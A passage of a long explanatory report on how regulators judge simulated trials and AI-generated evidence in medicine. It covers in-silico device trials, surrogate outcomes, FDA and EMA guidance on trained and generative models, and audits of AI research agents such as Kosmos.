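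They suggest the likely cause is that the virtual women never move. A tomosynthesis scan takes many times longer than a mammogram, so motion may blur it more (Badano, 2021, *In silico imaging clinical trials*), and blur matters most for very small objects. If so, leaving out motion favoured the new device, which is the wrong direction for an error when a company is seeking approval. The computer readers also knew where to look, whereas a radiologist has to search the whole image.

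The researchers adjusted the lesions until simulated mammography performed about as well as published studies suggested. As a precaution, they didn't analyse the performance of simulated tomosynthesis while developing the models, so the difference between the two techniques was a real test of the models.

VICTRE took 1.75 years instead of about four and needed roughly a third of the resources. The FDA based its actual decision on the human trial. Badano believes the simulated evidence would have led to a similar decision, though he led the project. He also warns against applying the models to other conditions in which they might fail. A much larger trial, with more than 100,000 participants, was still comparing the two technologies in 2024.

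### Blood flow in brain aneurysms

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that may burst. Doctors can place a fine mesh tube, called a flow diverter, across its opening so that the blood in the bulge slows and clots. *In-silico trial of intracranial flow diverters replicates and expands insights* (Sarrami-Foroushani, Lassila and colleagues, 2021) examines how often one such device would close the aneurysm completely.

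The FD-PASS trial used the shapes of 82 real aneurysms. The team simulated each with normal and with high blood pressure, for a total of 164 virtual patients, and counted the treatment as successful if the average speed of the blood inside the aneurysm fell by more than 35%. The success rate was 82.9% with normal pressure and 67.1% with high pressure, or 75% overall. The overall rate is the fair one to compare with three earlier human trials, because about half their patients had high blood pressure. One trial reported that the aneurysm had closed in 74% of patients after six months and 87% after a year. Another reported closure in 75% after about eight months, and the third in 77% after a year.

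The match is less precise than it looks. Closure becomes more common over time and reached 95% after five years in one trial, but the simulated measure doesn't correspond to any particular time after treatment. A prediction of 87% would also have matched one of the published figures. The virtual aneurysms also differed in size, averaging 9 mm wide, compared with 18, 15 and 5 mm in the human trials. In the trial with the largest aneurysms, nearly every patient received several devices, but each virtual patient received one.

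The 35% threshold came from a study of only 12 aneurysms. The team tried two other criteria and got success rates of 78% and 83%, so the overall figure doesn't depend much on that choice. But a model can predict the right rate and still be wrong about which patients will do well. The people whose scans the team used had not received flow diverters, so the team couldn't compare its predictions with individual outcomes.

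FD-PASS is more valuable for testing the device in the same person at two blood pressures, which no hospital could do. The results suggest that high blood pressure makes the device less effective, which the three human trials had not reported. This remains a hypothesis for a human study to test. The FDA had first approved this type of device in 2011, and Sarrami-Foroushani and colleagues report no regulatory decision based on their trial.

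### A surrogate that hid deaths

The fall in blood speed is a surrogate outcome, a quantity used in place of something patients care about. Surrogates can mislead even when they are measured correctly. The best-known example is a trial of heart drugs that involved no simulation. After a heart attack, patients with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed those beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. In the results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

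The drugs suppressed the extra beats but also triggered fatal rhythms. Researchers discovered this only because they counted deaths and had a placebo group. In a simulated trial with extra beats as the outcome, both drugs would have appeared successful, and predicting the beats more accurately would only have increased people's confidence in the wrong conclusion.

Flow diverters have a similar problem. Some aneurysms have burst after closing completely, so closure is an imperfect surrogate for preventing a stroke. FD-PASS depends on the link between blood speed and closure, and on the link between closure and the patient's health. Simulating the flow more accurately would not strengthen either link.

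### Two defibrillators and an unexpected result

An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a life-threatening rhythm. It should not do so for a fast but less dangerous rhythm, and manufacturers use different algorithms to tell the two rhythms apart. A human trial called RIGHT compared two devices, and the result contradicted its hypothesis.

Researchers later tested the two detection algorithms on about 11,400 virtual hearts. Each heart was a simple network of points and connections that produced the electrical signals of one of 19 rhythm disorders. The researchers drew the timing of the signals from ranges in the medical literature and counted how often each algorithm misread the rhythm. Their comparison agreed with RIGHT.

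This is a better test than reproducing a result that everyone expected. Modellers who relied on the common opinion of the two devices would have got the wrong answer. The algorithms were also known exactly, because they are software. But the mix of virtual hearts didn't match the mix found in real patients, so the study is stronger evidence of which device makes more mistakes than of how many. Pathmanathan and colleagues present it as a demonstration of what simulated trials could offer, and don't report that a regulator used it.

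### Letting virtual patients count only when they agree

A company can combine real and virtual patients in one trial. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe a Bayesian method for doing this, developed for fractures in the wires of implanted defibrillators. The number of virtual patients counted depends on how well the simulation agrees with the real trial, up to a maximum chosen in advance.

A simplified version works as follows. Suppose 6 of 200 real patients have a fractured wire, a rate of 3%. The company has set the maximum at 100 virtual patients. An agreement score a, between 0 and 1, determines how many of them count:

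n₀ = 100 × a

If the simulation predicts a fracture rate s, the combined estimate is:

(6 + n₀ × s) / (200 + n₀)

| Predicted rate | Agreement score | Virtual patients counted | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8 | 80 | 3.3% |
| 2% | 0.4 | 40 | 2.8% |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 3.0% |

The first two predictions are equally far from the observed 3%, but the 4% prediction gets more weight. The original method has the same asymmetry, because predicting too many failures is safer than predicting too few. When the simulation is far off, as in the last row, the company relies on data from its real patients instead.

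Adding 80 virtual patients reduces the standard error modestly, from about 1.2 to 1.1 percentage points, as much as recruiting 80 more real patients would. Because the number of virtual patients is capped, the result depends mainly on data from the real patients, however many simulations the company runs.

The weak point is that a small trial can easily miss disagreement between the simulation and real patients. If the true fracture rate were 5%, a trial of 20 patients would still have a 36% chance of seeing no fractures, and a simulation that predicted almost none would appear to agree with it. Virtual patients would get the most weight when there was the least evidence about whether the simulation was accurate. A company could reduce this risk by lowering the maximum weight for virtual patients in small trials.

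### What the accepted cases have in common

A simulation seems easier to accept when the question is narrow, scientists know the mechanism, an independent comparison is easy to make, and any error is likely to be on the cautious side. The table shows how well the cases fit this explanation.

| Case | Role | Narrow question | Known mechanism | Cheap comparison | Cautious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
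| Insulin simulator | Replaced | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Implant heating | Replaced | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by design |
| Drug interactions | Replaced | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Not always |
| Micra tines | Supported | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
| VICTRE | Repeated | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| FD-PASS | Repeated | Partly | Partly | No | Unclear |
| Defibrillators | Repeated | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |

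A narrow question and a known mechanism aren't enough, since the defibrillator study had both. The cases differ most in how easily a model can be checked against real results. Engineers can heat an implant on a bench many times before anyone relies on the model, and people with diabetes produce glucose readings every day. VICTRE could be compared with only one human trial, which had taken four years.

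The requirement that a model err on the safe side fits these cases worst, because the insulin simulator erred in the dangerous direction and is still the most successful replacement. Supervised human trials protected patients from its errors. Nobody runs a supervised heating trial before patients with a new implant go into a scanner, so the heating model itself has to err on the safe side. A regulator apparently needs either supervised human trials or a model that errs on the safe side.

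Whether a simulation is a good replacement for a test also depends on how accurate that test was. In a study that Balmus and colleagues describe, researchers used 1,213 simulated human heart cells to predict which of 62 drugs could cause a dangerous heart rhythm. The predictions were 89% accurate, compared with 75% for experiments on rabbit hearts. The model may therefore be a good substitute for the rabbit experiments, although it would be a poor substitute for a human trial because it is wrong about one drug in nine.

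Seven cases are too few to prove a pattern, and they aren't a fair sample. A company has little reason to publicise a model that a regulator turned down, so most of the failures that outsiders can study come from researchers who reported their own. Musuamba and colleagues complain that developers of drug models often make very strong claims with weak validation. In 2021 none of the three drug models they used as examples had formal regulatory approval. One was a simulator of the immune system, meant to help choose the dose of a tuberculosis vaccine. Its lack of approval fits the pattern, because much of the biology in such models is hard to measure and the modellers have to fill the gaps with assumptions.

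### Is repeating a known result worth much?

A sceptic can object that VICTRE, FD-PASS and the defibrillator study prove little because the modellers already knew the answer. They could have kept adjusting their models until the results matched it, perhaps without realising. Musuamba and colleagues describe a related "risk of tautology", in which a bias in the model or its inputs favours the desired result.

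The objection is right about the strength of the evidence, and a small calculation shows by how much. Suppose a good model has a 90% chance of matching a trial. A bad model might match an unknown result 20% of the time, but a known result 60% of the time, because its makers can tune it. If the model was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, a match with the known result raises the chance that it is good to:

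0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

A match with a result the modellers did not know beforehand raises it to 82%. A simulation that repeats an experiment comes closer to a prediction when it is harder to tune to the known result, as it was under VICTRE's rule against analysing tomosynthesis during development.

Repeating an experiment in simulation is worth doing because the simulation can fail to match the original. Anyone who read only VICTRE's overall result would have missed the disagreement about calcifications, which modellers now know they need to work on.

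Predictions made before the trial data exist are rarer than they appear. A model called DILIsym reproduced the liver damage caused by telcagepant, an abandoned migraine drug, and predicted a lower risk for four newer drugs of the same class. Balmus and colleagues note that clinical trials supported all four predictions. But their summary also shows that the trial data existed by the time the study appeared, so readers can't treat it as a forecast. Assuming that every new migraine drug was safe for the liver would also have given the right answer for all four.

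The SIRIUS programme is a cleaner case. It simulated 204,691 patients and predicted that inclisiran, an injection that lowers cholesterol, would reduce heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 25.2% over five years. It published this prediction before any trial had measured the drug's effect on those outcomes. Doctors already know that lowering cholesterol prevents heart attacks, so even if the prediction proves right, the model should also have to be more accurate than a simple estimate based on the fall in cholesterol alone.

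Each time a new algorithm moved from the insulin simulator into a hospital, developers could compare the simulator's predictions with results in people, which is the most useful kind of test. The model improved over successive versions. A regulator can obtain this kind of record by accepting a model for one early, well-supervised step and then checking its predictions against the results of the next.

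### Which AI-generated conclusions are similar

Some conclusions from AI systems resemble the simulations that regulators accepted. If an agent predicts that liver cells will break down half of a compound within an hour, the question is narrow, scientists understand the enzymes involved, and a laboratory can check the answer in a day. An AI-written program for an insulin pump is an even closer match, because a developer can test it in the same simulator as any other program. But the developer would need to be careful if the AI system had been trained in that simulator. The 2008 version underestimated the low blood sugar that follows too much insulin, so an AI system trained in it could have learned to give too much.

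The agent's broader conclusion that a compound poses little risk to the liver has almost none of these features. Many mechanisms, some of them unknown, could cause the damage, and the decisive test is a trial in people. The agent could also err in the dangerous direction by calling a harmful compound safe. A claim that a treatment will prolong life has almost none of these features either, however well the agent summarizes the literature.

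An AI agent that reproduces the result of a published trial has repeated an experiment, and that result may have been in its training data. A company should not treat this as a reason to skip the next trial. The Bayesian method could help if an AI system predicts outcomes for many patients, since the results from real patients in the same trial would determine how much weight the predictions get. It can't help with a single written argument, which has no set of outcomes to compare with those results.

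A company can sometimes make the agent's mistakes less dangerous, for example by using it only to reject compounds and sending all the others through the usual animal and laboratory tests. The agent would sometimes discard a good drug, which could be expensive, but its mistakes would not expose volunteers to a harmful compound that the usual tests would have caught.

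## How regulators judge trained models whose reasoning cannot be read

The simulations that replaced experiments rest largely on equations that an expert can read and criticise. A trained model has no such equations, and the FDA's 2023 guidance on simulation doesn't cover it. For its January 2025 draft guidance on AI, the FDA could reuse only the first steps of V&V 40, up to the risk rating, so it had to write its own list of later checks.

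### What the FDA asks for in place of physics

The maker of a simulated heart valve can defend the model by citing the laws of fluid flow, but the maker of a trained model has to rely on how the model was made and on its results. In the draft, the FDA therefore asks companies to describe the model's inputs and outputs, its architecture (how the network is laid out), how they trained it and why they chose this type of model. It also asks them to explain how they collected and labelled the data, and why the data suit the context of use.

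Developers use training data to set the model's parameters, tuning data to choose between versions, and test data to measure the finished model's performance. Some developers call the tuning data "validation data", a usage the FDA avoids. If a model is reported to have scored 95% "in validation", readers need to know which data the score comes from, because a score on the tuning data is not independent evidence.

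If the company started from a model that was already trained, the FDA wants to know what data it was trained on. This is easy to answer for a small image classifier, but a company that builds on a commercial language model may be unable to answer, because the leading developers don't publish their full training data.

The test data should be independent of the development data, such as data from a different clinical trial or health care system. The FDA also wants a confidence interval with every performance figure. Suppose the model that sorts Drug A's participants labels 300 people in the test data as low-risk, and none of them had the dangerous reaction. This result rules out only reaction rates above about 1%. If the company sent 2,000 low-risk participants home, as many as 20 could have a life-threatening reaction at home. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the company would need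 about 3,000 low-risk people in the test data with no reactions.

When a person works with the model, the FDA wants the company to test the two together. Suppose the model misses 10% of high-risk participants, and a physician judging alone misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent and either can keep a participant in the clinic, together they miss 2%. If the physician gets used to accepting the model's answer, together they miss close to 10%. Testing the model and the physician separately can't show which will happen.

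A trained model can also get worse without anyone changing it, when new inputs start to differ from the data it learned from. The FDA calls this data drift. If the manufacturer of Drug B switched to slightly greener glass, the camera system might start to misjudge fill levels. For models that stay in use in a factory, the FDA asks for a plan stating which performance measures the company will track, how often, and what result will trigger a retest.

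Most of these requests make sense for an AI agent that performs the same narrow task many times. But the developer of a commercial language model may update it, so a record collected in March may not describe the model in use in June. A company that relies on such a record should note the exact version it tested and repeat the tests when the version changes.

### What the draft leaves out

Besides drug discovery, the draft leaves out AI that only makes a company's work more efficient, such as a tool for drafting submissions, as long as its use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

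There is a good case for leaving discovery out of the draft's scope. A model that proposes a useless compound wastes money, but laboratory and animal tests follow before anyone takes the compound. The boundary is harder to maintain when one agent does both discovery and later work. If a company reused a liver report written for choosing compounds in an application to start a trial, the report would fall within the draft's scope, but the company might not have kept the records the FDA asks for. Companies that might reuse an agent's conclusions should keep those records from the start.

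The FDA also sets no minimum accuracy or sample size, and its two examples end once the model's risk has been rated. A company can see how to rate the risk of Drug A's model, but not how much testing a high rating requires.

Under ICH's M15 guideline, as published by the European Medicines Agency, trained models fall under the same framework as other models, so companies have to verify them, validate them and assess their applicability. ICH names overfitting as the issue to examine.

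An overfitted model has learned accidents of its training data as if they were rules. Suppose only five participants in the earlier trials of Drug A had the reaction, and the company knows 500 yes-or-no facts about each of them. Each fact is true of half the population, and none has anything to do with the reaction. By luck alone, about 16 of those facts will be true of all five people:

500 / 2⁵ ≈ 16

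A flexible model could use these facts as warning signs and score perfectly on the training data, but be useless for the next participant. A simulation is less prone to this mistake because its equations restrict the patterns it can fit.

### A tool that scores liver biopsies

MASH is a liver disease in which fat builds up and causes inflammation and scarring. Pathologists score the damage in biopsies to decide who may enter a trial and whether a drug has worked, but they often disagree.

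Suppose 30% of patients on a drug truly improve, compared with 15% on placebo, and the scoring is right 80% of the time. The trial will appear to show improvement in 38% of patients on the drug and 29% on placebo, so a difference of 15 percentage points shrinks to 9. The company would need three to four times as many patients to detect the difference.

PathAI, an American company, built a tool called AIM-NASH to make the scores more consistent. PathAI trained it on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, who had assessed over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials, according to Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool*. After a seven-week public consultation, the European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines adopted the *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* on February 27, 2025. Such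 an opinion means the agency accepts a method for a stated use, so companies don't have to defend it from scratch in every trial. The EMA announced that this was its first such opinion on an AI-based method. The FDA qualified the tool in December 2025.

AIM-NASH has a narrow context of use. It helps a single central pathologist score biopsies when patients enter a trial and at later visits, according to the maker's announcement in The Manila Times (2025). The pathologist remains responsible for the final score.

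The European committee concluded that the tool reliably determines disease activity and varies less than the usual consensus of three pathologists, Reuters reported. In the main validation study, published in *Nature Medicine*, Pulaski and colleagues found that pathologists with the tool scored inflammation and swollen cells more accurately than pathologists without it. For fat and scarring, their accuracy was not worse by more than a preset margin. The study tested the pathologist and the model together, as the FDA recommends in its draft.

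Consistent scores can still be wrong. The tool was trained on pathologists' judgements and the study tested it against pathologists' judgements, so the study could not reveal a mistake that they all make. A randomised trial gives some protection, because a tool that is slightly too strict will be too strict for both the drug and the placebo groups. The protection fails if the drug changes the look of the tissue in a way that makes the tool score it wrongly. The first trials of a new type of drug should therefore include some biopsies that pathologists score without the tool.

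Nobody can follow how AIM-NASH arrives at a score, but a pathologist can look at the same slide and disagree. A physician can't check the output of the model for Drug A this way, because it predicts a reaction that hasn't happened yet. A useful early question for anyone vetting AI-generated evidence is therefore whether an expert can check the output directly, even if nobody can follow how it was produced.

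### Predictions that can make a trial smaller

Unlearn.AI, another American company, trains models on past patients' records to predict how a new trial participant would do without treatment. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency issued a favourable opinion on PROCOVA (prognostic covariate adjustment), a more modest use of these predictions than replacing the control group with them. The opinion covers mid-stage and late-stage trials with continuous outcomes, such as a score on a memory test.

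With PROCOVA, both groups still consist of real patients. The company trains the model on earlier data, uses the expected quality of its predictions to plan the size of the trial, and then includes each participant's prediction in the analysis:

Y = a + bT + cM + error

Y is the participant's outcome, T is 1 for the drug and 0 for the control, and M is the outcome that the model predicted from information collected before treatment. The estimated effect of the drug is b. Patients differ a great deal before a trial begins, and M accounts for part of that difference, which makes b more precise. If a trial would need n participants without the predictions, and the predictions have a correlation ρ with the outcomes, it now needs about:

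n × (1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.5, a trial of 400 people could shrink to 300.

Bad predictions do little harm here. The company assigns patients to the groups at random, so the predictions are about the same in both groups on average and can't systematically favour the drug. If the correlation turned out to be 0.3 instead of 0.5, the company would have needed 364 participants. Its 300 would give it about a 72% chance of detecting a real effect instead of 80%, but no greater chance of winning approval for a useless drug.

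Replacing the control group with the model's predictions would remove that protection. Suppose untreated patients lose 4 points on the memory test, but the model predicts a loss of 6. A useless drug would then appear to reduce the loss by 2 points.

The agency could accept PROCOVA even though no one could read the model, because the trial's design limits the damage from a bad prediction. The company must still finalize the model and the analysis before it sees the results. An AI agent could forecast each participant's outcome from their baseline records in the same way, and reviewers wouldn't need to trust its reasoning.

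### Testing generative AI the way medicine tests doctors

A generative AI device can receive almost any question, so nobody can test it on every input. Medical students likewise sit exams that can't cover every patient they will meet, and then practise under supervision. In August 2026 the FDA's device centre suggested a "competency-based approach" modelled on this system in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency stresses that the paper proposes no policy.

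*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises the two parts of the approach. Benchmarking uses standard tests and datasets to measure a device's knowledge and behaviour outside the clinic. Clinical confirmation then examines the device under more realistic conditions. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, lists ten things to benchmark, including whether the device gives stable answers when someone rewords the question and whether it indicates uncertainty. For clinical confirmation, a company might run the device on old patient records, use it in a hospital with its outputs hidden from staff, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases or run a full prospective study.

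Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Device makers use "verification" broadly, for any check that a product meets its specification. V&V 40 uses the word more narrowly, and by its definitions both parts of the proposal are validation, because they compare a device's answers with answers that people consider correct rather than checking a calculation.

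Lenz's stronger objection is that acceptance criteria should follow from a device's design requirements, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for a device that may answer the same question differently each time.

Whether a device performs well enough also depends on whom it is compared with. The FDA is considering a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Suppose a median clinician agrees with the panel on 160 of 200 difficult cases and the device agrees on 170. The device does better than the median clinician but differs from the panel on 30 cases. Evaluators of research agents face the same choice, and for a new scientific question there may be no consensus to compare the agent's answer with.

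The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues that it should, because a study before launch covers one version of a device at one moment, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody foresaw. The consultancy works for device makers and has lobbied for this trade since 2024, but its point about unforeseen failures is good. Lenz notes that the device centre has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

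Monitoring works best when mistakes show up quickly. A bad insulin suggestion affects a patient's glucose within hours, whereas a wrong conclusion about liver damage might take years to expose. The prospect of later correction is therefore a poor reason to accept weaker evidence for such a conclusion.

For devices built on another company's language model, the FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file on the model. Device makers could then refer to that file in their submissions. This would partly solve the problem of undisclosed training data, although Innolitics reports that the FDA recognises developers have limited incentive to disclose. The device maker would still have to show that its finished product works.

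The FDA has little experience with generative AI devices. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* also found no authorised generative device. Innolitics, however, points to a product with a language model that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The language model conducts the conversation and a fixed protocol makes the decisions, which may explain why the counts differ.

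### The rules in December 2026

The FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug submissions is nearly two years old. The law firm Covington still described it as a draft in late August 2026, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. Companies can follow it, but the agency has marked it "not for implementation".

In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles for good AI practice in drug development, which the FDA says developers can consider. Among other things, the agencies recommend a clear context of use, checks in proportion to risk, good records of the data, and maintenance over the life of the model. They also recommend testing the complete system, including the people who work with it. These recommendations agree with the FDA's draft, so the European regulator is unlikely to ask for something very different from a company that follows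 the draft. But the principles are short and general, and don't specify how much evidence is enough.

Policy on generative AI devices is further off, and Covington expects that formal policy could take several months or years. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question whether the FDA has authority over devices that do a doctor's work. A senator has released a draft bill that would give the agency new powers over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

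The FDA's leadership has also changed repeatedly. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned on May 12, 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner* (2026), and Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner. In November the White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent post, and on November 30 the health secretary named Sara Brenner to replace Diamantas as acting commissioner. Bettelheim (2026), in *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief*, sees little chance that the Senate will confirm a permanent commissioner before President Trump's term ends.

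Brenner once held a senior medical post in the device centre, so the subject won't be new to her. But the people who ran the agency's AI work have left. Tala Fakhouri, named in the FDA's draft as the drug centre's contact, told Bilodeau in July that it was unclear who was leading the agency-wide effort.

The FDA is replacing "AI" with "super intelligence", including in its policy documents, according to RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as 'super intelligence' going forward*. The new term covers both a camera that checks vials and the most capable language model, so a company that describes its evidence as the work of a super intelligence has made no claim about the quality of that evidence.

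### Does trust require an explanation?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys supplied the standard term for processes that people can't follow. In a 2009 paper on computer simulation, he called a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know everything about it that bears, roughly, on whether to believe the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if human limits mean that person could never know all of this. Both a trained network and a simulation with a billion simple steps are opaque by this definition. But an expert can read the equations behind the simulation, while the numbers in a trained network rarely correspond to anything in physiology.

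Some researchers conclude that important decisions need a model that people can understand. Their best example comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the others at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues described it in 2015. One readable model had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. This was true in the hospital records, because doctors sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the rule to send such patients home, some would have died. A neural network was more accurate, but the team decided not to use it because it might have learned the same rule, or others like it, without anyone noticing.

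Independent test data would not have exposed the problem if the second hospital also gave these patients intensive care. Running the network in a hospital without showing doctors its predictions would have failed for the same reason. A trial in which the network decided who went home would have exposed the problem, but it would have harmed patients.

Drug A has the same weakness. Everyone in the earlier trials stayed in a clinic for 24 hours, where staff could treat the first signs of a reaction. If the staff watched frail participants most closely and stopped their reactions early, the data could make frail people look safe. Staff relying on the model would then send home the people who most needed to stay. A company could meet every request in the FDA's draft for independent data and confidence intervals and still miss this problem. The FDA asks whether the test data apply to the context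 of use, but someone must first think of the problem, which is easier when the model is readable.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek disagree in their 2018 paper *Grounds for Trust*. They accept that people can't follow a complex simulation, but argue that people don't need to. On their view, called computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that reliably gives correct ones. They list four grounds for calling a process reliable: passing verification and validation, giving results that hold up when someone varies the assumptions, having a history of success, and being built and judged by experts with relevant knowledge.

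The philosopher Alex John London defended accurate but unexplained models in 2019 by pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before scientists discovered how it relieves pain. Explanations can also mislead, as when cardiologists had a plausible but wrong account of why suppressing extra heartbeats should save lives.

A record of success should count for more than an explanation when the new cases resemble the old ones. Using the pneumonia model would have changed how doctors treated patients, so its record would no longer have applied. Explanations are most valuable for finding such differences between old and new cases, but only if they accurately describe the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that explanations added to an opaque model afterwards often don't. She recommends using readable models for high-stakes decisions from the beginning.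 That is sensible when a readable model performs nearly as well, but it helps little with images or long texts, where the best models are usually opaque.

### Which side the regulators take

Most regulatory documents tend to favour reliability. In its draft, the FDA responds to opacity by asking for "methodological transparency", a description of how the company developed the model. Such a description can't explain why the model labelled a particular participant low-risk.

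The European Medicines Agency came closer to requiring explanations in its 2024 reflection paper on AI. It prefers models that people can interpret, but accepts opaque ones if the company shows that interpretable ones perform badly.

| Document | Main grounds for trust | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|
| FDA simulation guidance, 2023 | Tests, and experts' reasons for accepting the equations | Both |
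| European reflection paper on AI, 2024 | A readable model where one works well enough | Explanation |
| FDA draft on AI, 2025 | Described methods and results on independent data | Reliability |
| ICH M15, 2026 | Verification, validation and applicability for every method | Reliability |
| Joint principles, 2026 | Predictive performance, with interpretability also considered | Mostly reliability |
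| FDA paper on generative AI, 2026 | Benchmarks, clinical confirmation and monitoring | Reliability |

The two European opinions on trained models also depend on reliability, but each model is used with a further safeguard. A pathologist can overrule AIM-NASH, and random assignment limits the harm from a bad PROCOVA prediction. The model for Drug A would have neither safeguard. Regulators have therefore shown that they will accept a model whose reasoning nobody can read when something else catches its mistakes or limits their harm, but not that they will accept one on its record alone.

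The FDA's proposal for generative AI would rely most heavily on a record. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that these AI models are "moving past a place where you can really see completely under the hood". Regulators who can't fully inspect a model have reason to test it more thoroughly, but testing may still not be enough.

### When the AI system supplies its own reasons

The agent's report on the liver gives reasons in plain English, which the model for Drug A can't do. Those reasons may not describe how the agent reached its conclusion, so they don't make the process any less opaque in Humphreys' sense. But a toxicologist can still assess them as an argument, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. For example, the toxicologist can confirm that a cited study used the dose the agent gives.

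Unlike a valid proof, which contains everything needed to establish its theorem, a report on a compound can be accurate for ten pages and still leave out the one study that found liver damage. The reader therefore needs to know about the process behind the report, in particular what the agent searched for and what it set aside.

The grounds that Durán and Formanek list help only partly. The company can verify the agent's calculations and have an expert judge its methods. It can also reword the question and run the agent ten times. If the agent rates the compound dangerous in three of the ten reports, its conclusion is unstable. Even if it rates the compound safe in all ten, it may have missed the same study each time. To find out, someone has to compare the agent's search log with a separate literature search.

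## How often AI research conclusions hold up when experts check them

A separate literature search might catch a missing study in one report. To decide how far to trust the agent's next report, the company would also need to know how often the agent's earlier conclusions were right. Several research groups have started to record this for AI agents.

### The Kosmos audit

Kosmos is an AI system from Edison Scientific, an American company. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research goal. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code, then produces reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code.

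*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) had scientists check 102 statements from three reports. A statement passed if the scientist could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The counts in the table fit the published percentages, and the last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each.

| Type of statement | Held up | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
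| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

A data statement might be that an enzyme was 40% less active in treated mice. A synthesis statement interprets such results, for example by concluding that the drug protects the liver by suppressing that enzyme. The agent's liver report also ends in a synthesis, so the most relevant figure is the 58% for synthesis statements, though the data are consistent with anything from about one in three to three in four. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 102 statements as independent, and one early mistake can make several statements in the same report wrong.

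The evaluators knew that an AI system had produced the statements, which may have made them stricter or more lenient. They didn't see Kosmos's code or citations, so they couldn't simply approve its work. When an unclear statement left an evaluator unsure, the team clarified it and asked for a definite answer. This probably raised the score, because a statement too vague to check is already flawed.

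Edison audited its own product and described the three reports as representative. The paper describes the evaluators as independent, but its contributions list credits several co-authors, including an Edison employee, with evaluating Kosmos's output. An outside group's audit of randomly chosen reports would be stronger evidence. Still, Edison deserves credit for publishing the poor result for synthesis.

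### Successes without the failures

Mitchener and colleagues also present seven discoveries by Kosmos. These are selected successes, so they can't show how often a run produces anything worthwhile. People also helped with some of them. In a project on solar cells, the instructions told Kosmos that it had previously miscalculated one measure of performance and that it should prefer the scientists' values. In a project on Alzheimer's disease, the team preferred the findings from an early stage of the run and rewrote the titles and summaries of those findings before Kosmos produced the final report. Scientists may well want to use a research tool this way, but these results don't show what Kosmos can do unaided.

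Laboratory tests of AI proposals are more informative when researchers report how many proposals they tested. In 2025 Kyle Swanson and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a team of AI agents had designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes COVID-19. Two of them bound better to recent variants in the laboratory. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) cites a lower yield from another system, which produced 21 genuine innovations from about 5,000 ideas.

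A 2% yield can be excellent when a laboratory tests every candidate and discards the failures, but it would be useless for conclusions that people intend to act on without testing. A reader who heard only about the two successful nanobodies couldn't tell which situation applied.

An outside test of Kosmos included a failure. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) rebuilt its analysis of three hypotheses about how cells respond to radiation and compared each result with results from random genes. This comparison matters because the activity of many genes rises and falls together, so even a meaningless set can seem to predict an outcome. If Kosmos reported that 12 genes predict survival with a p-value of 0.01, but 150 of 1,000 random sets of 12 genes did equally well, the finding would be unremarkable.

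The first hypothesis, which linked the gene CDO1 to the radiation response of breast-cancer cells, passed. The second, a 12-gene signature, was plausible but uncertain, and the third was false. Neither researcher lists an affiliation with Edison, but both knew whose work they were checking. Three hypotheses are also far too few to estimate an error rate. The test is more useful for showing that an expert had to run a new analysis, a comparison with random genes, to find the false result.

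### When agents write whole papers

A paper can contain mostly true statements and still not achieve its stated aim. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. Nine AI agents were given these conditions and attempted all 15 follow-ups with no time limit.

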